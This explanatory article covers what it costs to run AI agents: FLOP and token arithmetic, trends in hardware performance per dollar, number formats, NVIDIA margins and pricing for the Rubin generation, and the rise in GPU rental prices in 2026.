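# The falling cost of computation and the cost of running AI agents

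## How FLOP, dollars and tokens determine what an agent costs

An AI agent is a computer program built around a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The program calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a code editor, keeps a record of earlier steps, and stops when the model finishes or abandons the task. Every call uses computation, which costs money for chips and electricity. The cost of an agent's work depends on how much computation the work needs and how much computation a dollar buys. Newly bought chips provide more computation per dollar than older ones did, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. But rents for existing chips rose in 2026, and the best agents have often cost more to run than the ones they replaced.

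### Operations, parameters and tokens

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, written FLOP/s. Chips are usually compared with NVIDIA's H100, a GPU (a chip that does many such operations in parallel). The datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the model. Without sparsity the speed is half that, so the H100's peak for ordinary work is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

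A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set during training. Running the model afterwards is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, equates 380 words a minute over an eight-hour day with about 240,000 tokens, or roughly three quarters of a word per token.

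The number of parameters and the number of tokens determine how much arithmetic a model does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that each weight in use takes two operations per token: the chip multiplies the weight by an incoming number, then adds the product to a running total. The weights in use are called active parameters. Older designs use all their weights for every token, but many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some. DeepSeek R1 (2025), for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion at a time. Two FLOP per active parameter is a slight undercount, because the model also does some arithmetic for every earlier token it uses as context. This extra arithmetic can become large for agents with long records.

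### The cost identity

With these units the cost of a task is a matter of multiplication and division:

**cost per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP obtained per dollar**

The first two terms give the operations that the task needs. Dividing by the operations that a dollar buys turns them into dollars. The last term has parts of its own:

**FLOP obtained per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ cost of one chip-hour**

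Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. It's well below 100%, mostly because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory. The word can also mean the share of time in which the chip is doing anything at all, which can be much higher. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports GPU utilisation of about 65% for a model of 3.8 billion parameters that answered one request at a time on an Nvidia A100, producing about 45 tokens a second. But that output takes only about 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, around a thousandth of the A100's peak.

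Cost estimates often leave this term out. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% accept only a model's name and a number of tokens. It also reports that most academic estimates divide by the chip's theoretical maximum throughput, which amounts to assuming the chip is fully used.

A shorter form of the identity leaves out FLOP. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* divides a chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens it delivers in an hour. This formula is better when throughput has been measured, because the measurement already reflects utilisation. The longer form is useful for explaining why costs change. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) splits dollars per token into factors in much the same way, to treat cheaper hardware and more efficient models as separate trends.

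Counting an agent's tokens per task requires care because the model has no memory between calls, so the program resends the record of earlier steps each time. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The final record is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 1.3 million tokens of input over the whole task. Input tokens therefore far outnumber output tokens. Epoch AI models agent use as requests with 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. Providers can store intermediate results to skip most of the repeated arithmetic, and many charge less for the repeated tokens.

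Failed attempts also cost money. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) divides the cost of an answer by the model's accuracy to get the cost per correct answer. By the same logic, an agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per finished task, if telling successes from failures is free. Often it isn't, and checking adds a cost that this calculation leaves out.

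### What an hour of chip time costs

Because a buyer pays for a chip once and uses it for years, *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) calculates an hourly cost by adding depreciation (the purchase price spread over the chip's life), power and maintenance. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100 card. At $30,000 and a life of five years, or 43,800 hours, depreciation is about 68 cents an hour. The card draws up to 700 watts, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds up to 7 cents an hour before cooling. The chip's lifetime affects the hourly cost far more than power does. If the owner expects the chip to be obsolete after two years, depreciation alone is $1.71 an hour.

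The card also needs a server, a network and a building, which add to the cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a complete system of eight B300s, a newer and more expensive Nvidia chip, at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $2.85 per chip-hour.

All of these figures spread the cost over every hour of the chip's life. If the chip is idle half the time, each working hour costs twice as much. *The Reasoning Tax* includes this caveat about its own figures and adds that paying an outside provider by the token may still be better when demand is irregular.

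A renter pays by the hour and leaves those concerns to the owner. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026. The median advertised rate that week was $3.53, though the two series draw on different data. Owning should be cheaper for a company that can keep its chips busy. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, suggests that long-term rental could cost an AI company 1.5 times as much as owning the chips.

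### A worked example

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters runs on a chip that has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, rents for $2.74 an hour and operates at 20% utilisation.

- The chip achieves 0.2 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
- Each token needs 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- The chip therefore processes 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour.
- A million tokens cost $2.74 ÷ 3.6, or about $0.76.

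Epoch AI found that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour. At $0.76 per million tokens, the computation for such a task would cost 8 to 76 cents.

The $0.76 figure is a rough estimate because its inputs are plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and it assumes utilisation of 5% to 30%. Across those two ranges, the cost runs from about $0.25 to about $9.10 per million tokens, a 36-fold difference.

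Measurements suggest that the assumed 20% utilisation was too high for the H100, at least when users expect quick replies. With DeepSeek R1's 37 billion active parameters, the same arithmetic gives $0.28 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the figure at $0.59 on H100s serving each user 54 tokens a second. That estimate uses the cost of owning the chips, which should be lower than the cost of renting them. So the H100s achieved less than half the assumed utilisation.

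In the same comparison, R1 costs $0.082 per million tokens on the newer GB200, about a seventh as much. NVIDIA claims a much larger gap between two other chips of the same generations. It says the GB300 has only about twice the peak FLOP per dollar of the H200, but a cost per million tokens nearly 35 times lower. NVIDIA sells both chips and picked the comparison, so the 35-fold figure is probably close to a best case. Peak FLOP per dollar is still a poor guide to what a token costs, because newer systems also move data faster and so use more of their peak FLOP.

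### Why yearly gains multiply

Since the identity is a chain of multiplications and divisions, improvements in different terms multiply. Suppose that over one year better hardware raises FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.3, while the FLOP needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of 3. The cost of the task then falls by a factor of 1.3 × 3 = 3.9. If that pace holds, the cost halves about every six months and falls by a factor of 59 over three years. Even the smaller hardware gain matters over that period, because without it the cost would fall only by a factor of 27.

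In their model of training costs, Gundlach and colleagues use similar rates of 1.4 times a year for hardware and 2.8 times for algorithms, which again multiply to about 3.9 times a year.

The multiplication works only if the factors don't overlap. Falling token prices already reflect cheaper hardware, so multiplying them by a hardware trend would count the same gain twice. Changes in the factors can also offset each other. If an agent a year later uses four times as many tokens on the same task, because it reasons for longer or checks its work, and the cost per token has fallen 3.9-fold, the task will cost about the same as before.

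### Three prices that people confuse

"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to any of three measures. The price per token is what a provider charges for a million tokens of a particular model. The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any model on the market reaches a given benchmark score. The frontier cost is the cost of running the best models available at the time. These measures can move in different directions in the same year. Suppose the best model scores 60 on a test in the first year, and in the second year a new model scores 80 while a small, cheap one reaches 60. The fixed-performance price for a score of 60 can then fall while the frontier cost rises, if the new best model costs more to run than the old one.

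| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, best model | $10 | $10 |
| Tokens per task, best model | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Frontier cost per task | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Price per million tokens, cheapest model scoring 60 | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per task, that model | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Fixed-performance price per task | $1.00 | $0.30 |

The price per token of the best model hasn't changed, the frontier cost has risen fivefold, and the fixed-performance price has fallen by 70%. Buyers who always want the best model therefore pay more, while those who only need last year's results pay less. Epoch AI expects roughly this split if demand for tokens keeps outpacing the supply of chips, with frontier access getting more expensive and everyday users moving to smaller models that soon match earlier frontier models.

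Price per token is the easiest of the three to look up and probably the least informative. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares two models with 4 billion parameters each, so they should cost about the same per token to run. A million correct answers cost about as much as a soft drink from the model whose developers had trained it to give short answers, and about as much as a tank of petrol from the other.

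### Cost to the provider and price to the customer

The example so far has covered the cost of producing tokens, which most customers never see. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) describes two kinds of customer. One uses a model over the internet, owns no hardware, and pays for each input and output token. The other runs the model on rented GPUs and pays for the GPUs, with no charge per token. For the first customer, the cost of an agent includes the provider's margin.

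The margin seems to be modest where many companies can offer the same model. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculated the cost of serving two versions of Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download, on H100s rented at $2 an hour. Providers appeared to charge less than twice the GPU rent.

A developer's list prices can be much further above cost. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that it served its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 227 servers with eight GPUs each, which came to $87,072 a day at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. At list prices, the traffic would have brought in $562,027 a day, more than six times as much. That figure was theoretical, and the company said its actual revenue was substantially lower, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*.

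The accounts of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how fast the relation between revenue and computing costs can change. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the company's stock-market filing that it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing. That figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, and Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra also warns that the ratio isn't a gross margin, because the computing expense covers more than serving customers. The markup over the cost of serving alone must be higher, but the published totals aren't detailed enough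 to calculate it.

Revenue per dollar of computing rose about fivefold in five quarters. Some of that probably came from spreading research and training costs over far more customers, and some from cheaper serving. A provider whose margin can change this much could hold its prices steady while its costs fall sharply, or cut prices without any technical progress.

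## Purchase prices: how much computation a dollar of hardware buys

Studies of chip purchases usually report FLOP/s per dollar, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. This is easier to measure than FLOP per dollar, which also depends on how long the chip runs. For a fixed lifetime, the two rise at the same rate. Estimates of that rate range from 17% to more than 50% a year. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers defined performance and price.

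### The long record

Moore's law holds that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. It concerns only density, although people often apply it to speed or price. In his 2001 history of computing, the economist William Nordhaus instead measured how many instructions per second a dollar bought in CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary programs. This number doubled every 1.6 years, according to a table of earlier work that Epoch AI compiled in 2022.

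AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a CPU price-performance series in 2019 that goes back to 1940 and counts FLOP/s instead of instructions. In this series, FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years, which is a doubling every 2.3 years. Over two decades, doubling at that rate gives a gain of about 400 times, compared with about 5,800 times for doubling every 1.6 years.

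### GPUs from 2006 to 2024

AI developers mostly use GPUs and similar chips, so CPU history is only a rough guide to their costs. A 2022 Epoch AI study estimated that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), based on a regression across 470 GPU models from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch built the dataset by merging lists of 223 and 413 GPUs and removing duplicates. It also excluded GPUs from before 2006, because they couldn't do general-purpose calculation and their listed speeds were hard to verify.

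Among the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, but the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the full set could be chance. Epoch AI also suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories moving to better GPUs as their budgets grew. Among the 57 GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in some month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, significantly longer than for the full set. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years as the best description of the whole period.

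Bergal (2019) had found a much slower rate, with a doubling every 4.4 years. Epoch AI attributed the wide scatter of earlier estimates partly to small datasets. Bergal also tracked only the best GPU available at each date. Doing the same with Epoch AI's data lengthened the doubling time from 2.46 to 2.95 years, which leaves nearly a year and a half of the difference unexplained. Bergal's results also depended on the type of arithmetic. The 4.4 years applies to 32-bit numbers, while the same method gave 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers and 1.8 years for 16-bit numbers with a fused operation that multiplies and adds in one step. The 1.8-year figure rested on nine data points, which Epoch AI considered too few.

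Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, looked only at leading data-centre chips. A gain of 30% a year means a doubling every 2.6 years, close to the 2022 result. According to Epoch AI's notes on the method, he divided the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight, so his price per chip includes a share of the surrounding equipment.

### The average purchase since 2023

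All these studies treat a chip as one data point however many units the manufacturer sold. In 2026 Epoch AI published a study that weights chips by sales instead. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated:

**performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

Both sums include all the chips in the data, so the result is the total performance buyers got divided by the total they spent. A chip that accounts for 70% of spending gets 70% of the weight in the result. The data cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. They omit some smaller lines, such as Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, whose sales Epoch AI doesn't track.

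Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3 years across the interval). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of current estimates, still listed the 49% figure in November 2026.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The table below comes from the study's quarterly data. "Blackwell" is NVIDIA's name for the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. In the last column, an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

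| Quarter | Total spending (2025 dollars) | Share on H100 and H200 | Share on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Spending grew sevenfold between the first two rows, but most of the money went to one product, the H100, whose price fell only slightly. Average computation per dollar jumped when buyers switched to Blackwell. Because the data include only one such switch, 49% is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Growth measured from the first quarter to the last is about 40% a year, less than the fitted trend, because the regression gives weight to the steep climb in the later quarters.

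The purchase-price estimates compare as follows:

| Series | What a dollar is taken to buy | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, CPUs | Instructions per second | 1.6 years | 54% |
| AI Impacts, CPUs since 1940 | FLOP/s | 2.3 years | 35% |
| Bergal, best GPUs | 32-bit FLOP/s | 4.4 years | 17% |
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.46 years | 33% |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.07 years | 40% |
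| 57 best GPUs by month | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Rahman, leading chips with servers | FLOP/s | 2.6 years | 30% |
| Average purchase, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per second | 1.7 years | 49% |

Over three years, growth of 30% a year compounds to a factor of 2.2 and growth of 49% to a factor of 3.3.

### Number formats

The last row of the table uses a different unit, and this choice matters more than any other. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move, so the chip does more operations per second. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Language models are neural networks, which turned out to work well with low-precision numbers, so chip designers added tensor cores, circuits built to multiply large blocks of these numbers.

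Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, across 47 AI chips, a chip ran on average about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores than with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 13 times faster with 8-bit numbers. The H100 ran roughly 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers and 30 times faster with 8-bit numbers. At the usual pace of 32-bit progress, an eightfold gain would have taken about seven years. A series that counts only 32-bit FLOP, as the 2022 study did, leaves out these gains and can rank chips in the wrong order. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best 32-bit speed per dollar in the 2023 data, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 was about ten times better per dollar with 4-bit numbers.

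The 2026 study counts bit-operations, or operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the measure excludes the ordinary gain from shorter numbers and counts only speed beyond it. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over these years gained more operations per dollar than the 49% trend implies.

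NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, and its GB300, from 2025, make a good test case. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. That works out at 47% a year over nine years, close to the recent trend. But the 200 is in bit-operations. Speeds for both chips in other formats appear in a separate Epoch AI table, and dividing by the same price ratio gives very different results:

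| What is counted | GB300 speed relative to P100 | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 7 to 9 times | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| 16-bit operations | 120 to 130 times | 22 to 24 times |
| Bit-operations | about 200 times | about 37 times |

(The ranges reflect different versions of the P100.) The amount of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a dollar buys has barely increased in nine years. The GB300's score probably comes from its 4-bit speed. If so, the gain would be nearly 150 times when counting raw operations in each chip's fastest format.

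The same problem affects a comparison in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, which reports that the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and provides 17 times as much computation per dollar. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the H100 provides only eight or nine times as much per dollar. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would account for the remaining factor of two.

Gains within the Blackwell generation also depend on the number format. The GB300 scores a third higher per dollar than the GB200 in the 2026 study, although Epoch AI lists the same 16-bit speed for both. The improvement must therefore come from faster low-precision arithmetic, so buyers who can't use low precision don't benefit from it.

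### Speeds and prices in practice

Every GPU series above uses peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications. Epoch AI cites a range of 20% to 70% for utilisation, the share of peak speed actually achieved, in AI training. Low utilisation doesn't change the growth rate as long as it stays constant, but there are reasons to think it won't. In the 2023 data, peak speed doubled every 2.3 years while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only every four years, which should push utilisation down. Recent chips nevertheless seem to have improved more than their peak speeds suggest, at least for running agents. According to the November 2026 listings on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing capacity. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication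 between chips.

A chip's price is harder to establish than its speed. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, then clarified that prices would vary because the company wouldn't sell just the chip, Tom's Hardware reported. It also reported that resellers had charged the same amount for an H100 when demand peaked. Epoch AI therefore estimates what buyers actually paid, using reported transactions, order values and executives' statements. For the H100 it uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. It uses a single price for each of the other chips, so its estimates don't include any later discounts or price rises.

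Adjusting for inflation makes less difference; without it, the 49% becomes 45%. Researchers disagree about which index to use. Rahman used a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a series based on 32-bit speeds, uses consumer prices, on the grounds that they show what else the money could have bought.

The measured improvement depends heavily on whether a study follows the best chip or the average purchase. In the 2026 study, the chip with the best performance per dollar is Google's TPU v6e, which scored 5.7 when it entered the data in the third quarter of 2024 and 5.9 at the end of 2025. The inflation adjustment accounts for that entire rise. Over the same five quarters, the average purchase's score rose from about 1.0 to 2.3 because buyers moved their money to newer chips. An average can keep rising this way without any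 new technology, but only until most buyers have switched.

### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap

At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's H100. The ratio was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 for NVIDIA's much newer GB300. These figures don't show that Google and Amazon design better chips, because the prices were measured differently. Google and Amazon built their chips mainly for their own data centres, so there was no sale price to record, and Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. For NVIDIA's chips, it used the price to an outside customer, which includes NVIDIA's profit.

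Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* shows the size of that profit. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of about 80% on the chip.

With both chips priced at cost, NVIDIA's B200 provides roughly 50% more computation per dollar than Google's TPU v6e. The B200's 16-bit speed is about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3.5 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At $6,400, that is 5.5 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with 3.6 × 10¹² for the TPU v6e. The comparison slightly favours the B200 because Google's cost includes its partners' margins. Neither chip's cost includes the cost of designing it.

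The low cost is real for Google, which can run its own models on hardware it buys without paying NVIDIA's margin. An outside customer who rents a TPU pays Google's margin, which the study doesn't count. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs directly to other companies, so a market price may soon be available.

These chips have little effect on the 49% trend because buyers spent little on them. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 only from 2.32 to 2.18. But their weight in the average could grow. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. If the data continue to count such chips at cost, a shift towards them will raise average performance per dollar even if no chip improves.

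### What drives the gains and what offsets them

More transistors account for much of the long-run improvement. In the 2023 data, Epoch AI found that the number of transistors on an AI chip doubled every 2.9 years. If speed rose in proportion to the number of transistors, that would explain roughly four fifths of the growth in 32-bit speed. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, did not change significantly. Most of the rest must come from better design, which gets more arithmetic out of each transistor. Tensor cores and shorter numbers added far more speed for AI work.

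Some of these sources are running out. Manufacturing equipment limits a single die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) to 858 square millimetres, and large AI chips are already close to that. NVIDIA's B200 gets round the limit by joining two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. There is less room to shrink number formats, because developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains were gone by 2025.

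Cheaper transistors also lower the price less than one might expect, because the silicon is a small part of the cost. In the estimate of what a B200 costs to make, the two dies come to $900, so even free silicon would save only that much on a chip that sells for more than $30,000. Memory costs $2,900, packaging (joining the dies and memory into one unit) $1,100, and packages that fail their tests about $1,000. The rest is circuit boards, power parts and assembly. Epoch AI's notes on the method give wide ranges for several of these inputs, since NVIDIA and its suppliers don't publish them.

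Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending on AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. This is partly because each chip needs more memory. The B200 has 192 gigabytes, 2.4 times as much as the H100. Since the end of 2025, memory has also become more expensive per gigabyte.

NVIDIA's margin affects how much performance a dollar buys more than how fast that amount grows. If the company always keeps three quarters of the price, buyers get a quarter of what they would get at cost, but performance per dollar can still rise as fast as the technology allows. The margin affects growth only when it changes, and so far the changes have been modest. SemiAnalysis put the gross margin at above 85% on the H100 and about 80% on the B200. The margin for the whole company, which also sells servers and networking equipment at lower margins, was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October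 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). NVIDIA reported that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that quarter's revenue, so the company-wide margin is a fair guide to the margin AI buyers pay.

If competition cut that margin to 50% while costs stayed the same, prices would halve. This would give buyers a one-time gain equal to about 1.7 years of the recent trend.

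### The newest generation

NVIDIA's latest generation, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, November 2026). The main product is a rack, a cabinet of linked servers, with 72 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA lists each GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory and speeds of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit and 35 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit. It also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit inference, but that figure assumes sparsity.

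When NVIDIA launched the chip in January, it described 50 × 10¹⁵ as five times the speed of the GB200 and 35 × 10¹⁵ as 3.5 times. Both multiples imply the same speed for the GB200, so the difference between them comes from the sparsity assumption. Tom's Hardware gave the memory bandwidth at launch as 22 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2.

Nvidia publishes no prices, so the available figures are analysts' estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that large cloud companies will pay $55,000 per GPU and about $7.8 million per Vera Rubin rack, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, which draws on the same estimate, puts the GPUs at almost $4 million per rack, up from around $2.5 million. The rest of the rack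 therefore rose from about $1.5 million to $3.8 million, so a study of GPU prices alone would miss most of the increase.

Whether Rubin is a better buy depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, a Rubin rack is 1.6 times as fast as a GB300 rack but costs 1.95 times as much, so a dollar buys about 18% less computation. With 8-bit numbers, it is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell rack, and a dollar buys about 1.8 times as much computation. Rubin arrived a little over a year after the GB300, so the 8-bit gain is at least as fast as the 49% trend. Most new AI work can use 8-bit or shorter numbers, so the 8-bit comparison is more relevant for agents. But almost all of the gain depends on low-precision arithmetic, and there is little room left to reduce precision further.

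More expensive memory could also reduce the gain. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* describes a June 2026 analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, which puts the cost of a Rubin rack at $9.1 million and argues that lower estimates relied on outdated memory prices. Bernstein expects the price of memory for Rubin GPUs to rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. That would raise the cost of one GPU's memory from about $4,800 to about $15,300, and the higher figure is more than twice the cost of making an entire B200. At $9.1 million per rack, Rubin's gain in 8-bit computation per dollar over a $4 million GB300 rack would fall from 1.8 times to about 1.5 times, although a GB300 rack built with 2027 memory would cost more too.

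Bernstein also estimates that a complete data centre filled with these racks costs about $47 billion per gigawatt of power capacity, of which the GPUs account for roughly $14 billion, or 30%. Even a large fall in GPU prices would therefore reduce the cost of a new data centre by a much smaller percentage, unless memory, networking and buildings became cheaper too.

NVIDIA's upcoming Rubin Ultra rack looks even more expensive. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reports an estimate of $21 million, including $1.5 million for the GPUs' memory. Shilov adds that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, which starts in early 2027.

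## Rental prices: why an hour of chip time became dearer in 2026

Many AI companies rent chips instead of buying them, and rents don't have to follow purchase prices. Until October 2025, both buyers and renters benefited from falling prices. Buyers of new chips got more computation per dollar, and the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour. By March 2026 that rent had risen to $2.35. Rents for newer chips rose steeply in the autumn, then slipped in November.

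### How companies rent chips

The sellers are hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google) and neoclouds (companies such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out GPUs). *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the market by contract length. Short-term rentals, which last less than three months, include on-demand rental at a listed hourly price and spot rental of spare capacity that the provider can usually take back. Contracts of three months to about three years mostly serve smaller AI companies. The largest AI developers sign for four or five years and rent clusters of 24,000 GPUs or more.

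Most rental spending goes to longer contracts, whose prices buyers and sellers negotiate privately. The price of one-year contracts reacts fastest to a shortage, because they attract both ordinary customers and large ones that need extra capacity.

Listed on-demand prices respond slowly to demand. A provider typically keeps the same price for months while the share of its chips in use rises and falls, and raises the price only once all of them are in use. By then, the listed price may be for chips that are no longer available.

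### Why the indexes disagree

The H100's two mid-October prices, $2.74 for completed rentals and $3.53 for advertised ones, are measured differently. The index of completed rentals covers only neoclouds and gives larger rentals more weight, according to EconoTimes. The advertised price is the median of 36 listings by 34 providers, so a small, expensive provider counts as much as a large, cheap one. Big customers also negotiate, and an overpriced listing can stay up even if nobody rents at that price.

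SemiAnalysis publishes two further measures. For its one-year contract index, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and reports the middle half of the prices. It checks these against real transactions, including some it arranges itself, which give it a close view of the market but also some commercial interest in it. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the other measure, an hourly average that combines prices collected from providers with the survey results and gives hyperscalers the most weight.

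The composite did not reflect the shortage. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the midpoint of the one-year range rose by 38%.

### The H100 from 2023 to April 2026

The table uses SemiAnalysis' price history. The last column is the number of operations an H100 can do in an hour at its peak 16-bit speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, divided by the midpoint of the one-year range.

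| Period | Composite index | One-year contract | Peak FLOP per dollar, one-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Q2 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Q4 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Q2 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
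| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

In the two years to October 2025, FLOP per dollar on one-year contracts grew by 75%, or about 32% a year. This is close to the long-run trend in purchase prices, although the chip didn't change. Providers had spare GPUs and cut prices to keep them rented before the next generation arrived.

The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour cut the amount of computation a dollar could rent by 28% in five months, back to its level of spring 2024. For the model with 100 billion active parameters in the earlier example, the cost of a million tokens would have risen from 47 to 65 cents. Most observers had expected costs to fall faster once Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, became common.

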